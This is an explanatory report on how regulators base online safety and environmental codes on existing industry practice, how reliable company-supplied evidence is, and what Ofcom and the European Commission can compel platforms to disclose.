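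In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) ruled for a federal appeals court that the tugs were unseaworthy without working radio receivers, and upheld a decision that made the tugs share liability with the barges, which were also unfit. The court had unusually good evidence on radios, including that a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater that day after an earlier and milder forecast, so the court could see how cautious masters responded to a warning.

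Hand famously wrote that an industry may never set its own test of prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are so imperative that a firm has no excuse for omitting them, even if every other firm omits them too. The case did not require him to go that far, because some tugs already had radios and he held that the owners who thought them necessary were right. The holding therefore supports requiring firms to match the more careful firms in their industry. Only Hand's broader statement supports requiring a precaution that no firm has taken.

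A judge in such a case also has an advantage over a regulator. The barges had already sunk, and the court had to decide only whether one precaution would have kept those tugs out of that storm. A regulator writing a code has to justify a precaution in advance, for firms of every kind.

### Standards set by the best performers

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to tie limits on toxic air pollutants, such as mercury, to what the best-performing sources already achieve. For factories and other existing sources, the EPA must set a limit at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent of sources for which it has emissions information. In a category with fewer than 30 sources, it uses the best five. New plants must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar source. The EPA cannot relax these minimum standards because of cost, which it considers only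 when deciding whether to set stricter ones.

If the invented scam-advert market had 100 firms, with 20 at each level of performance, the best 12 would all remove 80 per cent, so the floor would be 80 per cent, double what the cautious regulator chose. With only five firms, the rule for small categories would average all of them, which gives 46 per cent again. The method needs enough firms to distinguish the best performers from the rest, and some online markets have only a handful.

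It also needs a common measurement. The EPA can order plants to test their emissions by a standard method and report the results, which lets it rank the plants. To do the same for platforms, a regulator would need every firm to define a scam advert the same way and estimate how many it had missed.

The 12 per cent floor also limits how far the EPA can cite a lack of controls as a reason not to act. The agency once declined to set limits for several pollutants from cement plants because it had found no plants using technology to control them. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled, in *National Lime Association v. EPA*, that the agency had to set standards for them anyway. Even without special equipment, some plants can emit less than others, for example because they use cleaner raw materials.

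The European Union reaches a similar result through negotiation. A European Commission office in Seville prepares a reference document on "best available techniques" for each major industrial sector, with a working group drawn from national governments, industry and environmental organisations. The Commission then adopts the main conclusions as binding law. These conclusions include the ranges of emissions that plants achieve using the techniques, and national authorities must normally keep each plant's permitted emissions within those ranges.

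A technique counts as available if industry could use it under economically and technically viable conditions, even if no plant in the country concerned does so. The documents also describe emerging techniques that are not yet ready for commercial use. Permits had often allowed emissions at the lenient end of the range, so a 2024 reform required authorities to set the strictest limit the plant can achieve.

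Most of the data come from plant operators, who fill in detailed questionnaires about their techniques, emissions and costs. National authorities usually collect the answers and pass them on. Environmental groups can challenge the figures in the working group but rarely have measurements of their own. Europe's regulator therefore depends on firms for information, but many plants answer the same questions, and their rivals and critics can examine much of the result.

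Under both systems, the strictest requirement a code can set moves from average practice towards the best existing practice. A regulator needs some other justification to go beyond the best performer, as with a technology-forcing standard, which sets a target that no existing product meets.

### Australia lets industry write the first draft

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, trade associations draft the codes. The online safety regulator, eSafety, must ask them for a draft and may register it if satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". Registration makes the code enforceable, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. eSafety may write a binding standard of its own only if a draft falls short. Parliament can strike down a standard but not an industry code, so the law makes it easier for eSafety to accept industry's version than to replace it.

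The first round dealt with the worst material, including child sexual abuse and terrorism. According to eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*, the regulator requested codes from six associations in April 2022 and received drafts that November. In February 2023 it told them the drafts were unlikely to qualify. *eSafety Commissioner rejects industry draft online safety codes* (Ray, 2023), a statement published by the charity ChildFund, said the drafts would have given Australian children less protection than they already had, which would mean industry had offered a code below current practice.

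The associations submitted eight revised codes in March 2023. eSafety registered five. It accepted a sixth, for search engines, after the associations rewrote it to cover generative AI. It refused the other two, one for messaging, gaming and dating services and one for a broad group of websites and apps.

eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) explains the refusal of the code for websites and apps. The draft did not require online file and photo storage services to look for known child sexual abuse or terrorist material, although offenders often used such services to distribute it. The associations cited privacy and differences between services. eSafety answered that hash matching could find known images without anyone reviewing the content, and that some of the main storage services already used such tools. Like Hand, it used the leaders' practice as an argument against the laggards.

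The regulator took a different approach to new material, which hash matching cannot find. It accepted that in many cases nobody had effectively tested the tools for detecting such material or used them at scale. So it wanted storage services to invest in disrupting and deterring the material, including by developing better systems to identify it. A code can avoid the circular demand for proof in this way, by requiring firms to work on a remedy before anyone can show that it is ready.

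eSafety also objected to a clause that excused storage services from enforcing their own policies if they considered themselves unable to review the material users reported. It feared that firms would judge their capability by how their systems happened to work at the time, and would not make feasible changes to the design. 5Rights raised a similar objection in Britain when Ofcom's final code told platforms to take down illegal content only where "technically feasible". Under either wording, a firm could gain by not developing the ability to act.

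In June 2024 eSafety registered standards for the two sectors whose codes it had refused. According to eSafety's *Industry standards to tackle worst of the worst online content*, the standards also cover some generative AI services that lack adequate controls against producing abuse material. The regulator's power to refuse codes led to stronger rules, but they came more than two years after it first asked for codes.

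The second round covered pornography and other material unsuitable for children. Industry drafted nine codes, and eSafety had registered all of them by September 2025, according to *Australia's digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025). Critics still thought the system favoured industry. Reset.Tech Australia's *How outdated approaches to regulation harm children and young people* compared a proposed industry code with codes that regulators had written elsewhere. The regulators' codes required maximum privacy settings for users up to 18, but the industry draft required them only up to 16. Reset.Tech is a campaign group and chose its own comparisons, though this one is specific enough to check.

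Australia is changing the system. An independent review recommended that eSafety write the codes itself and that the codes create no safe harbours. The government supported this in principle (Australian Government, *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, 2026). On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires companies to act against foreseeable harm. *Australia passes online safety law* (McGuirk, 2026) reports a maximum penalty of 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. The government intends the duty to replace the industry codes and standards after a transition, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026).

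Without a safe harbour, a company has less reason to cut back to a listed minimum, but it is also less certain what the law requires. The US ambassador argued that heavy penalties for "vaguely defined" harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and Australian officials also noted that some services might moderate more strictly than intended. In its May 2026 consultation paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, the Australian Government promised to treat the existing codes and standards as a baseline so that safety standards would not fall. Any protection that firms offer beyond that baseline will depend on how eSafety and the courts interpret the new duty.

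## How reliable is the evidence that firms supply?

Regulators that build codes on existing practice depend on firms to describe that practice accurately. Lying outright is risky for a firm, but it can also mislead regulators by withholding an unfavourable study, designing a study to favour its product, choosing a flattering measure of its performance, or overstating what a rule would cost. Much of the best evidence on these problems comes from medicines, pesticides and pollution control, where regulators have relied on company data for decades.

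### Studies missing from European dossiers

In the EU, a company that wants a pesticide approved has to supply the safety tests. It usually pays a laboratory to run them and submits the results to the authorities in a dossier. By law, the company must include every study it has performed or justify leaving one out.

Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, checked whether companies obey this rule by comparing what American and European regulators had received. They looked at studies of whether a chemical harms the developing brain, in which laboratory staff give rats daily doses during pregnancy and lactation, then measure the offspring's brains and test their behaviour. The EU does not always require such a study, but a company that has done one must disclose it.

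The researchers found 35 of these studies that companies had sent to the EPA and for which they could also read the European dossier. Nine, or 26 per cent, were missing from the dossier, and the researchers found no justification for any of the omissions. Bayer had sponsored three of the nine and Syngenta another three.

Three of the missing studies affected European decisions once the authorities obtained them, and Mie and Rudén judged that four more could. Syngenta's studies of the insecticide abamectin dated from 2005 and 2007, but Austria, which was leading the EU's review, had to request them about ten years later. They showed delayed sexual development in young rats, and the EU lowered the amount of abamectin it considers safe to consume. The lower limit will restrict or end some uses, such as on apples. Effects on the developing brain contributed to the EU's 2019 decision not to renew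 its approval of another pesticide, ethoprophos.

The true share of undisclosed studies could be higher than 26 per cent, because the method cannot detect a study that a company withheld from both regulators. It could also be lower, because companies may be more likely to leave out a type of test that the EU does not always demand. Mie and Rudén do not know why the studies were missing, and in some cases the company applying for renewal had not sponsored the study.

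Bayer and Syngenta denied wrongdoing at a European Parliament hearing in 2023. Extrakt's *Companies have downplayed harmful effects of biocides* reports that the companies said they had given the authorities all relevant information, and that Rudén was shocked to hear them describe deciding internally what was relevant. The European Commission considers that both companies breached their legal obligations, according to Chemistry World's *Finding the line between commercially sensitive information and public and environmental protection*.

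Even companies acting in good faith are poorly placed to judge which results are relevant, because a result that looks minor may matter alongside others. When an EU committee assessed the insecticide pymetrozine, it found several effects "of minor concern" across three studies, including one of the nine that Mie and Rudén identified. The committee concluded that these effects together showed the chemical could harm development.

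Regulators may also miss errors in a study they do receive. Mie and Rudén later re-analysed another of the nine, a 2005 study of the fungicide fluazinam. According to Stockholm University's *Scientists warn* (2026), they found six false statistical results that had concealed effects on the brains of young rats. The authorities had obtained the study after 15 years but did not spot the errors, and they did not request a better analysis even after the researchers alerted them to signs of harm. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has since asked Austria's food safety agency to recheck the statistics and expects conclusions by early 2027. Startmag's *In the EU, a fungicide is used whose safety is no longer certain* reports that the manufacturer, ISK, said it could not comment without the data behind the new analysis.

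If the re-analysis is right, a regulator's acceptance of a study is weak evidence that the study is sound. Industry has relied on such acceptance before. *Letter to the editor regarding "safety of safety evaluation of pesticides"* defended a company study of the insecticide chlorpyrifos and stressed that regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and the EU had reviewed and accepted it.

### Sound methods and favourable results

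Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether a sponsor influences results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

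In one review, industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 59 to 69. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. The review had too little data to tell whether sponsorship affected findings about side effects, which matter most to a safety regulator.

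The usual checks on quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on random allocation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment.

A trial can pass all these checks even if the question it tests favours the sponsor. For example, if a company tested its new painkiller against too low a dose of a rival drug, the new drug would look better than it is, even in a perfectly randomised and blinded trial. Mie and Rudén describe a similar problem with the pesticide fenamidone. Earlier tests had found effects on brain weight in one strain of rat, so the EPA asked Bayer to use that strain in its brain study. Bayer used a different one, and the EPA asked it to repeat part of the work.

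Some of the gap could also arise without bias, if companies mostly pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to expect will work. Because sponsors are not assigned to trials at random, the review cannot fully separate this effect from bias, but it concludes that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results.

The review's searches ended in 2015, and *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a later journal version by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covers the same period. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives newer figures from a sample that included 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. These percentages are probably higher than for sponsored trials in general, because researchers may cite a trial more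 often when its treatment works.

### A removal rate of 98 per cent

Platforms often publish a "proactive removal rate", the share of removed posts that they found before any user reported them. Suppose users upload 100,000 videos that break a platform's rules. The platform removes 10,000 of them, including 9,800 that nobody had reported. It can truthfully publish a proactive removal rate of 98 per cent, although it has missed 90 per cent of the violations.

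The rate can also move in the wrong direction. If the platform improves and removes 20,000 videos, 18,000 of them before any report, the rate falls to 90 per cent. If it instead hides the report button and no longer removes the 200 videos it found only through reports, the rate rises to 100 per cent.

To find out what the platform misses, somebody has to check posts that nobody has flagged. If the 100,000 violations were among 10 million uploads, a random sample of 10,000 uploads would contain about 100 of them. Allowing for chance, the estimated total would be between roughly 80,000 and 120,000, which would mean that the platform had missed about 88 to 92 per cent, provided that the reviewers recognised the violations. Surveys of users, such as one that Instagram ran internally, can add evidence about what people encounter.

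A company may track how often its moderation fails without publishing the figures. The *Notice of Filing of Partially Unsealed Complaint* (2024), filed by the Utah Attorney General's Office in the state's lawsuit against TikTok, alleges that the company recorded a "leakage rate" for violating content that escaped moderation. The alleged rate for material that sexually exploits children was 26 per cent, which an internal document described as missing one in four. Utah also alleges that human moderators reviewed only 0.25 per cent of comments, and that a 2022 internal survey put the accuracy of moderation at 39 per cent for harassment and bullying.

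Utah chose these documents to support its case. TikTok has accused the state of taking "misleading quotes and outdated documents" out of context, but it was responding to a separate Utah lawsuit about live video, according to Route Fifty's *New court records claim TikTok knew its LIVE feature was used to groom children* (2025). The leakage rate is also limited as evidence because it depends on how TikTok estimated the violations it had failed to catch.

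Even simple counts can be hard to interpret. According to the complaint, TikTok reported 596 cases of child sexual abuse material in 2019 and 288,125 in 2022. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or a combination of these.

Regulators that base codes on existing industry practice also need to know whether a firm uses the measures it describes. Utah alleges that TikTok told a United Nations human rights office that it used hash matching to find known abuse images, but acknowledged in an internal message from May 2021 that it did not. A regulator relying on public statements to count the firms that use hash matching would have included TikTok.

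### Predicted and actual costs

Few people go back to check what a rule eventually cost. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, note that agencies usually have no legal duty to do so and may find the answer embarrassing. The researchers compared later assessments of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with the costs regulators had predicted. The predictions were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

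These overestimates do not prove that firms exaggerate, because the researchers tested the agencies' estimates and treated industry's figures only as a possible influence on them. Agencies often overestimated the total cost because a rule reduced pollution by less than they expected. For example, an agency might expect plants to cut 1,000 tons at $100 a ton, for a total of $100,000. If plants cut only 600 tons at that price, the total is $60,000. The agency was right about the cost per ton but overestimated both the total cost and the benefit. For rules from the EPA and the US workplace safety agency, estimates of the cost per unit were too high about as often as too low.

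Agencies also failed to foresee cheaper technology. They consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. In the best-known example, American limits on sulphur dioxide, industry's own early estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits were selling for about $150 when the researchers wrote. That comparison uses industry's highest estimate, so it shows how large the error can be rather than how large it usually is.

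Harrington and colleagues cite work showing that firms may gain by either overstating or understating their costs, depending on how the regulator will use the figure. If the regulator will set a pollution charge to match reported costs, firms have reason to understate those costs to keep the charge low. If it will use the reports to decide how many tradable permits to issue, firms have reason to overstate their costs to obtain more permits. A firm may also want a rule if it sells a product that others would need in order to comply. DuPont owned patents on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, so it may have seen a phase-out as a chance to win customers.

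Ruth Ruttenberg and Associates' *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), a report for the foundation of the campaign group Public Citizen, put more of the blame on industry, listing poor and inaccurate information from regulated firms among the reasons agencies overestimate costs. Agencies misjudge benefits too. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* describes later reviews by Resources for the Future, the research group where Harrington and colleagues worked. Of 22 rules or requirements, regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25 per cent, underestimated the benefits of six and been roughly right about the other six.

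A regulator therefore has no good basis for cutting every industry cost estimate by a fixed percentage. It would do better to ask for the assumptions behind each estimate, and ask the firms a few years later what they spent.

### What company evidence is still good for

A regulator that ignored company studies would know much less about safety. Brain development tests are expensive, and laboratories had tested only about 165 chemicals under the official guidelines by 2020. The evidence of harm from abamectin came from Syngenta's own studies. A previously missing study of the pesticide fenamiphos changed nothing when European regulators finally read it.

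A company's interpretation of its results can mislead even when its data are useful. In six of the nine cases, Mie and Rudén could compare the highest dose that the laboratory considered harmless to the offspring with the one a regulator chose after reading the study. The regulator chose a lower dose in four of them. Regulators can make such corrections only if they receive the full study.

Several safeguards make company evidence more reliable, but each leaves some problems in place.

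| Safeguard | What it helps to reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a study before it starts | Studies that later disappear | Studies that began before the rule |
| Fixing the protocol and analysis in advance | Outcomes or statistics that change once results are known | A design that favoured the product from the start |
| Giving others access to raw data | Mistakes and selective analysis | Anything the study did not record |
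| Having a public body commission the study | Effects that a sponsor might have designed the study to avoid | Products the body cannot afford to test |

Since March 2021, EU law has required companies to notify EFSA of new pesticide safety studies before or when the studies begin. If the authorities enforce this strictly, it should stop companies from withholding new studies. But the rule does not cover older studies, and companies seldom repeat those when they renew an approval. When Mie and Rudén wrote, only four of the EU's 318 approved substances, excluding microorganisms and low-risk substances, had first been approved within the previous five years. Most of the evidence will therefore come from studies that predate the rule for many years.

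For older studies, regulators can consult each other's reports. BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute, generally checks its foreign counterparts' reports when it leads an EU review, according to its *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products*. Mie and Rudén also suggest using laboratory inspections. Government inspectors already visit test laboratories and can see lists of the studies performed there, so regulators could compare those lists with the dossiers to find missing studies.

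Medicine has made more progress in sharing trial protocols than in sharing trial data. Of 409 highly cited trials with industry sponsorship, 359 had a full protocol available, but only five made their data available to others. Access to the data can change what researchers conclude about a drug. Roche withheld some trial data on the flu drug Tamiflu from independent researchers for several years. Once they could include those data, the evidence no longer supported the claim that the drug reduced serious complications.

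### From medicines to software

The figures from medicines and pesticides do not show that software platforms withhold 26 per cent of their safety studies, or that platform experiments are 1.27 times as likely to favour the company. Software companies have similar incentives, though, and may find selective reporting easier.

A pesticide study follows an official guideline and ends in a formal report. A platform's A/B test may leave only a few charts and an internal message, and the company's staff may not regard it as a safety study. The Online Safety Act Network's *Annex B*, part of its evidence to Ofcom, points out that a test meant to increase engagement can reveal harms such as addiction. A duty to disclose "safety studies" could miss those results.

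Software tests are also easy to repeat. Suppose a platform tests a useless safety feature 20 times, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance that at least one test shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the regulator sees only a test that shows a benefit, it will think the feature works. The same risk arises when AI developers evaluate their own models many times and choose which results to report.

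A single honest test can hide harm by averaging. If a change to the feed lowered wellbeing by 10 points on a 100-point scale for the 2 per cent of teenagers who linger on dieting videos, and had no effect on the rest, the average fall would be 0.2 points. The company could fairly describe that as negligible. A regulator would have to know to ask about the 2 per cent.

Evidence on costs applies less well to online platforms. Many of the rules that Harrington and colleagues examined required physical changes at factories and other workplaces, while a rule on feeds may mainly take up engineers' time and reduce a platform's advertising income. The online safety codes are too recent for a similar comparison of predicted and actual costs.

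In some respects, software companies can produce better evidence than drug or pesticide makers. They can randomly assign millions of users to different versions of a product and record what each one sees, without waiting years for results. A regulator that doubts a platform's test of its feed could choose the users, outcome and length of a new test, and have an independent analyst examine the raw data. The new test would also measure the current version of the feed, which may have changed considerably since the company ran its own.

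## What can a regulator force firms to disclose?

Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order a platform to test its own feed on terms that Ofcom sets. Ofcom did not yet have this power, or several others in the Act, when it drafted its first codes. Platforms regularly refused officials' requests for data in 2021, but a platform that refuses Ofcom now risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

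### From draft notice to penalty

Ofcom's main tool is the information notice, a legally binding demand for specified documents, data or answers. According to its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), Ofcom can send one to platforms and search engines, businesses that support them (such as app stores and advertising networks), and anyone else who appears to have the information or be able to produce it. Ofcom can also demand documents held outside the UK. Its other powers are more intrusive, and it expects to use them less often.

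| Power | What Ofcom can obtain | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Documents, data and answers, including information the recipient has to generate | The demand must be proportionate to how Ofcom will use the information |
| Remote viewing | A live view of a system or test | Ofcom can watch but not operate the service, and must give seven days' notice |
| Interview | Answers from people connected to the service | Only during an investigation |
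| Skilled person's report | An outside expert's findings | Mainly for suspected failures or a risk of failure |
| Audit | A check of the firm's records, systems and safety measures | Ofcom can watch live tests only on equipment at UK premises |
| Entry and inspection | Documents and equipment at the firm's premises | UK premises only, in exceptional cases |

Before sending a notice, an Ofcom official considers why the regulator needs the information, how much of a burden collecting it would be for the recipient and whether Ofcom could get it elsewhere. Ofcom then normally sends a draft so that the recipient can point out unclear wording or an unrealistic deadline. It may skip this step if it fears that a firm would destroy documents. The final notice states what information Ofcom wants, why it wants it, the format and the deadline. Ofcom can also make a regulated firm name a senior manager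 responsible for the answer.

The recipient must answer every question completely and accurately. If it lacks some of the information, Ofcom expects it to explain why and describe where it looked. Ofcom can also ask follow-up questions, which are as binding as the originals. Coglianese and colleagues point out that incomplete answers are very hard to detect when reporting is compulsory. These rules partly address that weakness, but Ofcom still depends largely on the firm's own account of its searches.

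The *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom to issue a provisional notice of contravention if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a firm has not complied. The firm can respond before Ofcom reaches a final decision and sets any fine. It is a crime to knowingly give Ofcom false information or to deliberately destroy documents it has demanded. Prosecutors can also charge the named manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent such an offence.

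### Ordering a test

The firm's staff run any test that Ofcom orders, but Ofcom can choose the data and the conditions. For example, it might supply a set of images and ask how many a detection tool catches, or ask the firm to assemble a sample of users with certain characteristics. Ofcom can watch by screen sharing, and can order the test again after the firm has fixed a fault.

In the earlier example of the video platform, Ofcom could use this power to find out how often the feed recommends clips promoting eating disorders to accounts that behave like teenagers interested in dieting. Ordering a new A/B test of the altered feed would be harder. Ofcom prefers to use separate test servers where firms have them, and does not expect to demand open-ended tests. A test server can show what the feed would recommend, but not how real teenagers would respond over several weeks. The power is therefore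 better suited to measuring exposure than to finding out whether a remedy works. But this platform has already run an A/B test, so Ofcom could demand the results if it knew or guessed that they existed.

### Silence, wrong answers and 69 million age checks

In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer an information request. Ignoring the request did not protect the provider, because anyone could see that the site had no age checks. A firm whose breach was visible only in its internal records might prefer to pay £30,000 than disclose them, so Ofcom would need to threaten it with a much larger fine.

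Ofcom imposed two larger penalties for wrong answers under an earlier British regime for video-sharing platforms. In July 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million for supplying inaccurate data about its parental controls. In March 2025 it fined the company behind OnlyFans £1.05 million for supplying inaccurate information about its facial age estimation. The company had told Ofcom that the system triggered further checks for anyone who looked younger than 23, but the real threshold was 20. Both companies reported the errors to Ofcom themselves, so the cases do not show that Ofcom can detect a false answer on its own.

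Ofcom can learn more by collecting information from many services at once, as it did for its July 2026 report on age checks, which covered 32 pornography, dating and social media services. Together, these services completed 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The report found that the checks had deterred children from visiting pornography sites, but Ofcom saw no material fall in the amount of harmful content that services in general were showing to children.

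The number of age checks does not show how many children got past them. Ofcom suggested that children might be using VPNs, which can hide a user's location, or borrowing adults' details and accounts. It also suggested that recommendation systems might be failing to filter out harmful content. A stricter age check would help with borrowed details, but not with a feed that shows harmful clips to users the service has correctly identified as children. Ofcom recommended that services measure how well their age checks work, which suggests that some could not supply this information.

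### What Ofcom learned about X and Meta

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026, after reports that people were using the AI chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children. Besides using its formal powers, Ofcom announced that its researchers would examine X and Grok through accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the evidence revealed a different problem, which was that accounts without a verified age could, in certain circumstances, open pornography meant to be behind an age gate. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to illegal content and related complaints, without deciding whether X had broken its duties to children.

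X also reports to Ofcom under separate commitments on illegal hate and terrorist content. In May 2026 it promised to review users' reports of such content faster and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). X met its review-speed targets in the first report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively the company removed illegal content.

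A platform can review reported posts quickly but fail to remove many of the illegal ones. Suppose users report 1,000 posts, of which 500 are illegal. If moderators review all 1,000 within a day but wrongly leave 300 illegal posts online, the platform meets a one-day review target despite missing 60 per cent of the illegal posts. To discover this, a regulator would need someone independent to review a sample of the moderators' decisions.

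In March 2025 Ofcom formally requested risk assessments from large services and some smaller, riskier ones. Its *Online Safety in 2025* (2025) then listed "clearer risk oversight" among the things industry had to work on in 2026. In October 2026 Ofcom opened its first investigation of Meta under the Act, over whether the company adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants, a feature for disappearing content, before launching it in May (Fox, 2026, *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*). Ofcom has not reached a finding. A service that rates its own risk too low can escape the measures in the codes that are meant for high-risk services.

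In February 2026, Ofcom made its most ambitious demand so far, asking Meta, TikTok and X how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demand in court. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* that Meta saw no clearly defined regulatory purpose in the request, which covered seven of its services. TikTok argued that Ofcom had bypassed a separate monitoring regime that has its own safeguards, and X called the notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the new online safety regime was working, and that it had already narrowed the request.

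The High Court ruled for Ofcom on 30 October, rejecting the argument that the requests were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The ruling should help Ofcom demand evidence about the regime as a whole as well as about a suspected breach. But it came about eight months after Ofcom issued the notices, and TikTok said it was considering the judgment.

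### Has compelled evidence changed a code?

There is no clear public example so far of a code measure based on evidence that Ofcom compelled a company to disclose. The Act allows Ofcom to issue notices to prepare a code, and Ofcom says it will generally use its formal powers to obtain any company information it relies on in a published consultation or decision. Compelled evidence has therefore probably contributed to some of the measures adopted in 2026, but Ofcom's November announcement did not attribute any measure to such evidence.

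The moderation figures probably did not shape those measures, because the High Court ruled only 17 days before the announcement. They could matter more for the next version. If comparable figures showed that users of one platform see much less harmful content than users of another, Ofcom could ask what the first platform does differently and consider adding that practice to the code.

### The European Commission and TikTok Lite

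Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can demand documents and data, inspect premises, and order a platform to give access to its algorithms and explain them. Unlike Ofcom, it can interview only people who consent, and its maximum fine for a false or incomplete answer is lower, at 1 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

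But European law requires these companies to produce and publish more evidence without being asked. They must assess their risks every year, pay for an independent audit, and publish reports on both, although they can remove confidential passages. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

The Commission enforced this last duty in 2024, when TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission feared that the scheme was addictive, especially for children. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. TikTok missed the deadline, and on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended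 them itself two days later. In August the Commission accepted a binding commitment from TikTok to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently.

The Commission did not have to prove that the rewards were addictive, because it could object that TikTok had launched them without first assessing the risk. The case was a limited test of the law, since TikTok was giving up a new scheme in two countries rather than its main feed, and no court examined the Commission's reasoning. But it shows that a regulator's demand for evidence is much stronger when the law already requires the firm to have that evidence.

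The Commission also fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because the company's public archive of advertisements was inadequate and partly because it had obstructed researchers' access to platform data.

### Knowing what to ask for

A regulator can demand only documents that it can describe. Ofcom could first request a list of every experiment that changed what under-18s saw, with the outcomes the platform measured, and then choose which results to read. The list would include A/B tests that the platform does not regard as safety studies, which a request for safety studies could miss.

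Broad requests have drawbacks too. They cost firms more, which makes it harder to show they are proportionate, and they can overwhelm a regulator with material, a problem Wagner describes as information capture. Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* puts Ofcom's spending on online safety in 2026/27 at about £88 million. Ofcom has estimated that the Act covers more than 100,000 services, so an even split would leave less than £900 for each. In practice, Ofcom concentrates on the largest and riskiest services and sees much less of the rest.

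Ofcom can order a platform to generate new data, but it cannot recover logs that the platform has deleted. This matters most when a child has died and a coroner wants to know what the child saw online. A later update to Ofcom's *Statement* (2024) explains that, since 30 September 2025, Ofcom has had a duty to issue a "data preservation notice" when a coroner gives it certain information about such a death. The records of an old product experiment have no such automatic protection, and a platform may delete them long before a regulator asks for them.

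### Trade secrets and legal privilege

A British firm cannot withhold information from Ofcom on the grounds that it is a trade secret. The firm can mark the information as confidential, but Ofcom decides whether to accept the label. Confidentiality mainly limits what Ofcom can do with the information afterwards. Under section 393 of the Communications Act 2003, it is a crime to disclose information Ofcom has gathered about a business unless the business consents or the disclosure is for a specified purpose. One exception covers disclosure that Ofcom considers necessary for its online safety work, so it can sometimes publish company information to explain a decision.

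Ofcom relied on section 393 when replying to a request for the evidence behind X's commitments on terrorist content (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK’s Ofcom wins legal challenge over secrecy surrounding meetings with Big Tech* that a judge had also upheld Ofcom's refusal to release details of its meetings with large platforms. Clean Up The Internet, the campaign group that brought the case, said it would appeal.

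Such secrecy may encourage candour, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors the regulator missed, as researchers did with the European pesticide studies. Platforms will eventually have to publish some figures themselves. Ofcom's *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025) set a target of summer 2027 for the first mandatory transparency reports from services in the Act's special categories.

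American firms can claim trade secrets as property. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them. The court held that the law would take the companies' property without compensation.

Legal privilege is a stronger barrier in Britain because it prevents Ofcom from seeing the information at all. It protects confidential legal advice and communications made mainly for litigation. A company cannot make a safety study privileged just by sending it to a lawyer. Ofcom expects companies to summarise anything they withhold and explain why it is privileged, but Ofcom cannot easily test that explanation without reading the document.

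### Compelled speech in California

In the United States, companies can also argue that forced disclosure violates their right to free speech. In 2024, two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considerably strengthened this argument.

In August, the court in *NetChoice v. Bonta* held that a reporting requirement in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act probably violated the First Amendment. The law required online businesses to write a report on each service that children were likely to use, assessing risks such as exposure to harmful content and setting out a plan to reduce them. The state's attorney general could demand a copy, but the reports would not be public. The court reasoned that the requirement still made companies give opinions about harmful speech and act as censors for the state.

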